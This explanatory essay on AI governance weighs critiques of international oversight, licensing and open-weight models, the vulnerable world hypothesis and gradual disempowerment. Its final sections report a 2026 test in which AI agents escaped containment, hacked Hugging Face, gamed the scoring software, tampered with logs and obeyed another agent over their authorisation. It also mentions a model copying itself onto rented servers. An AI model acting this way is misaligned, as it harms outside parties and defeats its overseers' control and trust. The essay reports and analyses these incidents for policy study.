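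Caplan concedes that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is "the lesser evil". He doubts that people can recognise such cases, because they have so often found problems intolerable that turned out to be bearable. In a summary for Econlib (2008), he warned that people who want a world government to handle catastrophes could be preparing the way for a worse catastrophe. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises the similarly drastic remedy of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some invention may destroy civilisation by default.

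Central oversight could be more dangerous if it is set up in response to a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) finds that the political economy of AI makes coordination "close to impossible", and advises states and companies to plan how they would pursue it after an AI crisis. Frightened governments could then agree to powers they would have refused before the crisis, so it is sensible to settle an institution's limits in advance.

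### Policing speech

In 2023 the researchers Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel proposed a non-profit International Agency for AI. Its tasks might include developing tools against misinformation and examining how governments could penalise people who spread it widely. The Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* objects that such an agency would become a judge of truth. The agency wouldn't punish anyone itself, but a president who wanted to silence a critic could cite its experts and claim that a neutral outsider had made the judgement. The Reason Foundation also asks who would represent "society at large" on such a body, and who would choose these representatives.

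This is a strong objection to giving an AI agency any say over what is true. It doesn't affect the main texts of 2026 much, because neither the Finnish-Norwegian appeal nor the Paris Call asks an institution to judge speech. It does apply to some of the more ambitious plans. Bengio's 2024 list of threats includes AI that persuades voters, and an inspector would have to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation. The MIRI draft would restrict speech directly by forbidding people to teach or publish some kinds of AI research, though it would do so because the research is dangerous, not because it is false.

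The Reason Foundation accepts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has measurable goals and members who agree to inspection. It doubts that anyone could inspect generative AI this way, because the technology changes quickly and countless people use it for purposes nobody can list. This objection holds for people using chatbots, but few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and an inspector can count their chips. The objection therefore supports creating an agency with a narrow job rather than having no agency at all.

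### Licences that protect the leaders

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would create a dangerous gap between people who have a full AI model and people who can only use it as a restricted service. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for frontier models. Many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

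Howard argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer, can always do harm in the wrong hands, so a regulator who wants to rule out misuse must keep the public away from the model itself and offer only a filtered service. The people inside the company can still study the model, retrain it and use it to build a better one, so their advantage grows. Everyone else who wants power then has a reason to steal the model, get a job at the company, or train another, which Howard estimated in 2023 would cost about $100 million. A licensing board would decide who could build the technology at all, which could make it "the most powerful group in the world".

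Krasodomski (2026) argues that the problem also arises between countries. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, he asked readers to take Anthropic's warning about AI seriously, but not to use it as "cover for entrenching US labs" or escalating rivalry with Beijing. A licence based on American safety tests might keep Chinese models out of other countries' markets even if its designers were sincere about safety.

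A dispute in 2026 shows how closely the leading companies are involved in making AI rules. In July, the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most developers use, organised an open letter against the idea. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first, and that OpenAI and Google signed within days, after their absence became news. The US government then decided against a ban, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

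The other dispute began in October, when someone leaked a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had written. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said it had shared the text with a few congressional offices because policymakers wanted to see its proposals written as a bill (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The bill would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than passing nothing.

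The October dispute supports Howard's fear that large companies will shape regulation, although he worried about strict rules that only rich companies could meet, while Mowshowitz complained that the bill would have removed too many existing rules. A company can benefit from either. Dropping regulation would solve only the first problem, but a regulator that drafts its own rules and hires its own experts could help with both.

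A licensing scheme could also exempt all but the most expensive models, so that universities and small companies would never need a licence. Howard would presumably answer that a newcomer has to build the most expensive models to challenge the leaders, and he would be right about any company with a serious chance of catching up.

### Single points of failure

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that keeping AI in a few hands would make society more fragile. They call this approach nonproliferation, and count licences, chip export controls and bans on open-weight models as examples. If thousands of products depended on the same model, an attacker who found one flaw could exploit them all, as computer worms did when they spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers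 at a few companies could study the best models closely enough to find their faults. And if a model leaked, a country that had relied on keeping it secret might have few other defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that governments could enforce the limits. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that nuclear inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium, which is hard to make, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions delay the spread of AI only briefly. The paper predicts that governments seeking a longer delay will have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. The MIRI draft's limits on research suggest that this prediction is realistic.

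The comparison with uranium leaves out advanced chips, which inspectors could track from the factory. But chips are a weaker bottleneck than uranium because better algorithms keep reducing how many chips a developer needs.

Even a few months' delay can be useful. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed models, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). A software company could fix many flaws in that time, though a hospital with old equipment might not. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions may help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

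Spreading AI across more developers helps protect against a flaw in one model, because other models may not share it. But it also creates more chances for a dangerous model to escape, and a single escape could harm everyone. Suppose each developer has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of letting a dangerous model escape. The chance of at least one escape in a year is then about 6 per cent with three developers and about 87 per cent with a hundred.

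### What the critics would do instead

Caplan would keep many independent governments and let individuals use new technologies freely, but closely monitor how governments use them. Howard would regulate what people do with AI rather than who may build it. He would hold those who cause harm liable and make organisations disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, sometimes requiring safety checks first. He also supports open models because he thinks most people would use them to create and protect.

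Others defend open models on political grounds. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) describes them as the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) reports that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wants everyone to have cheap, open access to the best AI because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. DeepSeek releases open models, so his view suits his employer.

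Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative, resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm from AI and recover, wherever it comes from. For example, someone writing a fraudulent email can ask a model for help with several innocent-looking tasks, so the model may be unable to detect the fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can still stop it. Resilience also includes early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and support for a free press. Narayanan and Kapoor want several regulators instead of one in charge of everything.

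These proposals can be tested on a small group with a dangerous model and on a rogue AI.

| Proposal | A small group with a dangerous model | A rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent governments (Caplan) | Each country polices its own territory | Each country responds alone unless several agree to cooperate |
| Liability and rules on use (Howard) | Courts punish the group afterwards; checks protect laboratories and infrastructure | Rules limit which systems the AI can reach; its developer or user may be liable |
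| Open models (Howard) | Attackers and defenders both have the model | More people can study it, but nobody can recall the copies |
| Resilience (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Defenders fix software and screen orders for dangerous materials | The same defences limit the damage it can do |

Resilience works best against threats from small groups, especially in cybersecurity. Kapoor and Narayanan note that software anyone can download has long been able to find security flaws faster than any person. It became a core defensive tool because defenders had better access to their own systems. The internet's early years were much rougher, when 15-year-olds brought down major websites, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to cause similar trouble for schools, hospitals and power grids.

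Biological attacks are harder to absorb. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. But a supplier in just one country without screening could undo much of this. Biological resilience therefore also needs common international rules, though these would apply to DNA suppliers rather than AI laboratories.

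Liability does little to stop people who expect to die in their own attack, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. Howard also argues that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Howard could call that test a use of the model, but then his rules on use would have to cover what companies do in their own labs, which is much closer to the regulation he opposes.

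Resilience could help a great deal against a rogue AI of roughly human ability. The model that copied itself onto rented servers would have fewer places to hide if software were well patched and firms checked who was renting. These defences might not hold against a superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models and multiple regulators could make one harder to control. They recommend pursuing both cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

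### Critics who doubt the danger and critics who accept it

Narayanan and Kapoor can recommend this because they consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips stole them to save time, its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. They treat AI deceiving its testers as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect the deception.

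Because they doubt the danger, they also think restrictions based on it lack legitimacy. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a serious argument against severe measures, but a weaker one against incident reports or independent tests, which they support.

In 2023 Howard wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do. He argued that licensing could make things worse even if AI became a catastrophic threat, because the more powerful AI became, the more dangerous it would be for a few people to control it. Evidence that AI was becoming powerful would therefore strengthen his objection. Caplan's objection, by contrast, would be weaker if there were evidence that humanity was doomed without action.

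Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House accepts the danger and wants international action. In December, in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), he called on Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control, with the support of the United States and China. His warning about entrenched American laboratories therefore sets a condition for good oversight rather than giving a reason to reject it.

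### Inspecting AI without owning it

Supporters of oversight can reply that a few companies already have much of the power the critics fear. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers account for roughly 88 per cent of American businesses' use of AI models through paid online connections. The ITU reports that a small number of companies and countries control most of the computing power, talent and data that frontier development needs. *Artificial Power*, a report by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, describes OpenAI's power as unaccountable. James Hughes, who has supported world government since the 1970s, argues in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (2008) that anarchy has risks just as government does.

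Open models weaken this reply but don't defeat it. Mozilla puts them about four months behind closed models on average, so a company that dislikes its supplier can switch to an open model. But Hedlin notes that most of the capable ones come from Chinese developers. Open release also spreads the use of AI much more widely than the ability to build it, because downloading a model doesn't give anyone the means to train its successor.

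National control has its own dangers. In 2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast argued that the US government's retaliation against Anthropic for resisting it had shown how much leverage the government has over private companies. The government decides, for instance, who may build the power stations that data centres need. A president who wanted AI for mass surveillance could use this leverage without help from an international agency.

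An agency could also inspect AI without owning it, as the IAEA does with nuclear reactors. It could check the size of training runs and the results of safety tests without holding a copy of any model. Such an agency would have much less power than a single international AGI project, to which critics apply the "One Ring" argument that nobody can be trusted with so much power. It also wouldn't worsen the software monoculture that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because companies could go on building different models.

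Caplan would answer that powers tend to grow, as would Kapoor and Narayanan. The IAEA's history is mildly reassuring, since the agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades without becoming a world government. But far more companies want advanced AI than ever wanted to build a reactor, so an AI inspectorate would face more people trying to get round its rules, and its member states would have more reason to keep adding to its powers.

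## How the two risks compare with other catastrophes

The right institution for overseeing AI depends on which catastrophe it has to prevent, and there are others besides loss of control and concentration of power. Chip counts by an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA could expose a company that was secretly building an AI system it couldn't control, but they wouldn't stop a terrorist from misusing a model that anyone can download.

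Other possible AI catastrophes include weak-actor misuse, war between AI-armed powers, and gradual disempowerment. In the war scenario, governments keep control of their AI and none dominates the rest, but AI makes war faster or more tempting to start. In gradual disempowerment, people lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them, although no AI rebels and nobody seizes power. None of these AI catastrophes has happened, so the table's entries for them describe what people who worry about them expect.

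| Catastrophe | Who or what causes it | How fast it comes | Can people reverse it? | What warning there is | Past cases | Whom a rule must bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A misaligned AI system, usually after a developer's mistake | Hours to years | Perhaps early on; probably not against a superintelligence | Misbehaviour in tests, which a capable system might hide | Agents that broke out of tests in 2026; none that people couldn't stop | Every developer able to build or retrain a dangerous model |
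| Concentration of power | A government, company or small group with obedient AI | Months to years, perhaps with a sudden coup | Yes, until lock-in | A growing lead and weakening courts; secret plans give none | Many dictatorships, but none worldwide | The strongest governments and companies, including the rule's enforcers |
| Weak-actor misuse | Individuals or small groups | Hours to weeks | Society can usually recover; the dead can't | Little, beyond suspicious purchases or online activity | Terrorist groups that sought biological weapons | Anyone with access, and suppliers of models and materials |
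| War between AI-armed powers | Rival governments | Minutes to months | Partly, over decades | A political crisis, but perhaps none before a first strike | Cold War near misses, without modern AI | Governments and their armed forces |
| Gradual disempowerment | Millions of separate decisions to use AI instead of people | Years to decades | Yes at first, with growing difficulty | Slow changes in wages, taxes and who makes decisions | Partial parallels, such as states that live on oil | Employers, governments and AI companies in most large economies |
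| Nuclear war | Nuclear-armed states | Minutes to days | Partly, over decades | A crisis, then minutes after launch | Two cities in 1945; near misses since | Nuclear-armed states and those that could join them |
| Engineered pandemic | An attacker or a laboratory accident | Days to months | The outbreak can end; the deaths can't be undone | Early infections, if doctors recognise them | Natural pandemics, but no engineered one on that scale | Laboratories and suppliers in every country |
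| Climate change | Billions of emitters | Decades | Slowly and only in part | Decades of measurements | Already under way | All large emitters, through their governments |

### Where the answers call for different institutions

Restricting access suits weak-actor misuse because threats and persuasion work badly on the people who have to be stopped. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), calls them the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person devastate the world or would take thousands of separate attackers. If the number needed could be anything from one to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers would prevent devastation in only about 6 per cent of cases. Keeping the weapon out of everyone's reach works however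 many willing attackers there are. For AI, that means licences, checks on customers and limits on releasing open-weight models.

A rule that restricts the strongest AI to certain companies and governments is a reasonable way to deal with terrorists, because few of those organizations would release a plague. But it also creates the gap in power that Howard feared from licensing. If only five companies may hold the best models, a would-be dictator needs to take control of only those five.

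A rule that binds governments suits concentration of power much better. Few organisations could use AI to dominate a country or the world, and most of them depend on data centres too large to hide easily. The rule also has to bind the people who enforce domestic law, because a national regulator can't be relied on to stop the president who appointed its director. Inspectors from other countries might at least notice that a model had begun following instructions only from the president's office.

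The same rule could fail to cover an accident at a small laboratory. Even if every government kept a promise not to use AI for domination, a start-up with forty employees could retrain a leaked model to work unsupervised for weeks. If someone then set up a server badly, the model could copy itself elsewhere, even though the start-up wanted only customers and no state had broken the treaty. To prevent this, the treaty would have to make each government supervise small developers on its own territory, which would require many more inspections and give the state considerably more power.

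Neither rule is enough to prevent war between AI-armed powers. The governments that sign an arms-control agreement are also the ones that might break it, and testing weapons for obedience wouldn't help, since each side wants obedient weapons. The agreement would have to limit what armies deploy and give their generals a way to check on one another.

Loss of control could also happen much faster than climate change. Countries can negotiate over emissions every year because the climate changes over decades. If a model began copying itself between servers, governments might have only hours to respond, so somebody would need authority to order a shutdown without a vote. A council that acts by consensus could write the rules for such an emergency but would probably be too slow to manage one. Governments can also learn from accidents whose effects can be undone, as they did with cars, but they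 might be unable to reverse lock-in or regain control of an escaped superintelligence. Requiring approval before development therefore makes more sense for these two risks than for ordinary AI faults.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's paper gives a general theory of such dangers, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn many white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which are harmful or mixed. It has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He attributes this to luck, and adds that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent".

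Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people and governments have a wide range of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half, lasting over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

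He describes four types of vulnerability:

- **Easy nukes (type 1).** Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people would bring it about. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Weak-actor misuse of AI belongs here if AI makes a comparable weapon easy to build.
- **Safe first strike (type 2a).** Powerful actors can cause devastation and have strong reasons to do it. His example is a Cold War in which each side could find the other's missile submarines, so whoever attacked first would survive. War between AI-armed powers fits well, and Bostrom notes that AI, drones and better sensors already threaten to weaken nuclear deterrence.
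- **Worse global warming (type 2b).** A great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the total is devastating. Gradual disempowerment resembles this type.
- **Surprising strangelets (type 0).** A technology carries a hidden danger, so that even well-coordinated people would go ahead and be wrong. The example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into a different kind of matter.

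Loss of control could come from a danger that developers know about or from one they have missed. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is an example of a missed danger. American scientists expected it to yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. An AI laboratory could make a similar mistake about a model that everybody believed was safe. Better research would then be the main protection, because an agreement wouldn't stop developers who all shared the mistake.

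Bostrom instead groups a race to superintelligence with the "safe first strike" scenario. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. This seems to describe 2026 better, as the heads of leading companies publicly warn about loss of control while continuing to build AI. Developers who know about a danger but feel unable to avoid it face a coordination problem, which an international agreement can help with.

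Concentration of power doesn't fit any of the four types well, because a permanent dictatorship need not kill 15 per cent of humanity or halve its output. It might count under a stricter version of the hypothesis that Bostrom also mentions, which is limited to extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's potential. But in the paper he more often treats concentrated power as part of the solution. He writes that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, it would theoretically suffice if one superpower became dominant enough to impose safety measures on everyone else in an emergency. Someone worried about terrorists could therefore end up recommending the concentration of power that other supporters of oversight most fear.

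He reaches this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Stopping all technological progress is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though slowing the most dangerous technologies can help. Changing human motives would take too long and leave too many people unchanged. That leaves preventive policing that can intercept almost anyone preparing an atrocity, and global governance that can make states cooperate even against their strongest interests.

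Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such policing might require. Everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings, and officers in a monitoring station look into anything suspicious. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output. He also thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support drastic measures, including locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

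A government could find its opponents with this surveillance equipment as easily as it could find terrorists. Bostrom acknowledges that even a system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which someone would only have to switch on. He shares Caplan's fear that a world government in the wrong hands might never permit an alternative. As a partial safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use of the system and hiding everything an investigator doesn't need. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. But he doesn't say whether, overall, the protection would be worth the danger. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way, and in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) he also warns against relying too heavily on governance.

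The risk that oversight leads to totalitarianism depends on which AI danger it is meant to prevent. Policing citizens wouldn't stop one government from attacking another when it could safely strike first, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on states that controlled their citizens very effectively. Inspectors could prevent a race to superintelligence by watching large data centres instead of people, as long as the most dangerous systems need thousands of chips. If a laptop could run an AI capable of designing a pandemic, chip inspections would be useless and the case for watching everyone would be much stronger. Acting while the hardware is still large and scarce is therefore probably safer for liberty than waiting.

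### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of civilisation without any sudden leap in AI. Economies, governments and cultures mostly serve human interests today, partly because people steer them by voting, shopping and going on strike. A less obvious reason is that these institutions need people in order to function. AI that did most work better and more cheaply would end that need, and people would then also find the institutions harder to steer.

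For over a century, about 60 per cent of American output has gone to labour, and consumers buy around 70 per cent of it. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. The competitive pressure that Bengio described in 2023 would push even reluctant managers to hand decisions to AI. If most income eventually goes to AI-run businesses that trade with one another, those businesses could outbid people for land and energy. People might stay comfortable but lose their influence, or in the worst case be unable to afford necessities while the economy appears to be booming.

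Governments also depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence helped people gain schools and the vote. States that live on oil revenue tend to listen to their citizens less, and a state that taxed AI companies instead of workers might do the same. Automated police and armies could never refuse an order. Harmful ideas in a culture used to die out with the followers they ruined, but AI could keep such ideas going without human followers. An early, mostly harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users spread its conversations online, later models learned from them, and a few lines of instructions can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

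Fixing one of these systems can put more strain on another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. People can still buy food, but their income now comes from a government that no longer depends on them.

This scenario differs from the two main fears because it requires neither a rogue AI nor anyone gaining unchecked power. Every system may do exactly what its owner asked while the overall result gets worse for people. The chief executives who hand over decisions may end up with little influence of their own, much as English landowners lost ground to industrialists despite starting with most of the wealth. Tests for deception and rules against coups would not catch the problem. The end could still look like loss of control, since humans could no longer direct the systems they lived under, and the automated police would help anyone who wanted to seize power.

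The argument has weak points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios that examines Kulveit and colleagues' version in detail, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long plateau would give voters and legislators time to adapt. The comparison with oil states is also less gloomy than it seems, because Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil and has remained one. It saves most of its oil revenue in a national fund and pays for most of its budget from ordinary taxes, so its government still depends on its citizens. Other governments could do the same, but Norway's example can't show whether democracy would survive in a state that no longer needed its people's money or work.

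Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual loss of control. They suggest measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output and how many major company decisions AI makes. To slow it, they suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. Countries would need to coordinate, because one that gave up the profits to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in the countries where people had the least say. The agreement would resemble a common tax policy more than a system of laboratory inspections. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes a different approach but reaches a similar conclusion. It treats gradual loss of control as the unintended result of many interacting systems, and argues that much of the remedy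 lies in how society adopts AI and meets people's basic needs.

### How official lists classify the risks

The most prominent official surveys leave little room for concentrated power. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

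- Malicious use covers scams and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

None of the report's section headings mentions concentration of power, although India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword that this edition reviews it. The first edition, from January 2025, had a section on market concentration, which was mainly about many industries depending on a few companies' models. Market concentration is a real problem, but a competition authority can break up a monopoly as long as the government is stronger than the company. It couldn't stop a government that uses AI to abolish elections. The omission from the headings is striking because Bengio,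 who chairs the report, lists concentration of power as one of his three categories of catastrophic risk.

The narrower scope of the 2026 edition explains some of this. Bengio and colleagues focused on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left broader social effects to other bodies, including the UN's scientific panel. The categories also make concentrated power easy to overlook, because a system that obeys a dictator isn't malfunctioning, and the sections on malicious use deal mostly with criminals and attackers rather than rulers.

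The report covers gradual disempowerment slightly better, perhaps because Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper on it, belonged to the report's writing group. A footnote distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people lose control by relying too heavily on AI. The main discussion deals only with the active kind, and the section on autonomy covers part of the passive kind.

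The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to law because it gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers of the most advanced models must always assess these four, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The drafters revised the list several times, and Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, notes that early drafts also included violations of fundamental rights.

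The code mentions concentration of power only as one of many examples, alongside pollution, privacy and discrimination, that companies should consider when they look for further risks. Yet it has several features that the code treats as signs of a systemic risk. It can happen quickly, it may be impossible to reverse, and a small number of people can cause it. A company that followed the code in good faith would have to test whether its model resists being shut down, but could decide for itself whether its own power deserved attention.

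The two documents also define loss of control differently. Under the code, humans have lost control of a model when they can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. The international report reserves the term for cases in which regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. An agent that escapes from a test for a weekend might therefore count under the code but not under the report. If the proposed international institution is to convene governments whenever someone loses control of a model, it will have to choose a definition. The code's wider definition would give governments more warning but also more false alarms.

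### Nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change as comparisons

In mid-September 2026, a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The same week, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

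The history of the atomic bomb does offer a warning about races. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, and they kept working after Germany's defeat. Most of them supported international control of atomic energy, such as the Baruch Plan, but by then they had little say. The American monopoly lasted four years, and Bostrom writes that it would have lasted only another year or two without Soviet spies. An AI company that starts racing because it fears a rival could also find reasons to continue after the rival falls behind, and its lead might be even shorter than the American monopoly.

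The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in other ways. A thief can make thousands of copies of a stolen model, but not of a stolen warhead. Private companies build most frontier AI and sell it to the public, whereas governments own nuclear weapons. A country that gave up advanced AI might also lose large benefits in its hospitals and offices, which giving up nuclear weapons would not affect. Finally, people can disagree about whether an AI incident was a warning or a software fault, while it was clear what had happened at Hiroshima.

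The nuclear record is mixed. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only nine states have them, but the superpowers kept building until the world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986. John F. Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. One estimate based on known near misses puts the chance of avoiding a war between the superpowers at less than even, though the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was always very low. Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords in 1945 that making war rare would not be enough, because "great and serious war has got to be abolished" (quoted in EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*). War has continued since then without a nuclear war destroying the world's cities. Partial measures may be good enough, or humanity may have been lucky, and we can't tell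 which from a single history.

The nuclear analogy is least helpful on concentration of power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done more to stop new states from acquiring nuclear weapons than to make the existing nuclear powers give theirs up. A similar arrangement for AI might let the United States and China keep the most capable systems while other countries promised not to build them. This would reduce the number of places where a rogue AI could emerge, but it would also make the dominance of two governments official. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a fairer precedent because it bans chemical weapons for all its members, including the great powers.

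Infectious disease is a better comparison for an AI that escapes. A pathogen copies itself and crosses borders without anyone's help, and it can come from a small laboratory as well as a large one. One careless country can undo everyone else's precautions. Bostrom argues that a state that refused the necessary safeguards against an easily made doomsday virus, perhaps to protect its citizens' privacy, would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates. Quick reporting of outbreaks also resembles the incident reporting that governments and companies asked for in the autumn of 2026. But a capable AI, unlike a virus, might read the plans for containing it and change its behavior to evade them. Doctors also have centuries of experience with epidemics, while no one has comparable experience with escaped AI.

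Climate change is the closest match for gradual disempowerment, because the harm comes from ordinary people and companies doing what benefits them. Bostrom imagines an action that would save each person a small share of their income but devastate civilisation if half the world took it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt that many. A company that replaces an office of accountants with AI could save far more, so appeals to restraint are unlikely to work without taxes or rules. Climate negotiators can measure temperature, but measures of human influence barely exist yet. Unlike warming, disempowerment would also reduce people's political power to respond the longer it continued.

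## How strong the evidence is for each risk

Nobody has yet permanently lost control of an advanced AI system or used one to seize a country, so the evidence for both risks is indirect. The evidence for loss of control comes mainly from incidents in 2026 in which AI agents attacked outsiders during tests, and from experiments that repeated one of those incidents. The evidence for concentration of power consists of a long history of coups and dictatorships, a theory of how AI could make them easier, and some facts about who runs the leading AI companies.

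### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on a set of 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The company intended the agents to work separately and offline, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck got online and left one another messages. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers, and took control of a group of computers in OpenAI's own research network. Of the problems they discussed, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no model had solved.

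Two outside groups, the model evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, briefly investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents took part between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked on every problem. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI chose the dates for the review, so the count excludes earlier activity, which began in May.

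The incident is good evidence that containment can fail without the people in charge noticing. An OpenAI team saw an agent passing messages and getting online in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise how much the agents were communicating. Agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and an alert exposed them on 19 July. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also estimates that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT can make such behaviour over 100 times rarer. That is reassuring about the public product, but a new model spends weeks or months in the laboratory before release.

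The agents' written reasoning shows that concern about harm only weakly restrained some of them. One agent noted that an attack on Hugging Face would be unauthorised, and paused. When another agent told it to go ahead, it carried on as though it had permission from someone in charge. Yet some agents read the same messages and refused to join in, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Most of the agents already had the right answer to their problem, but carried on because they expected the scoring software to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

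### Anthropic's four incidents

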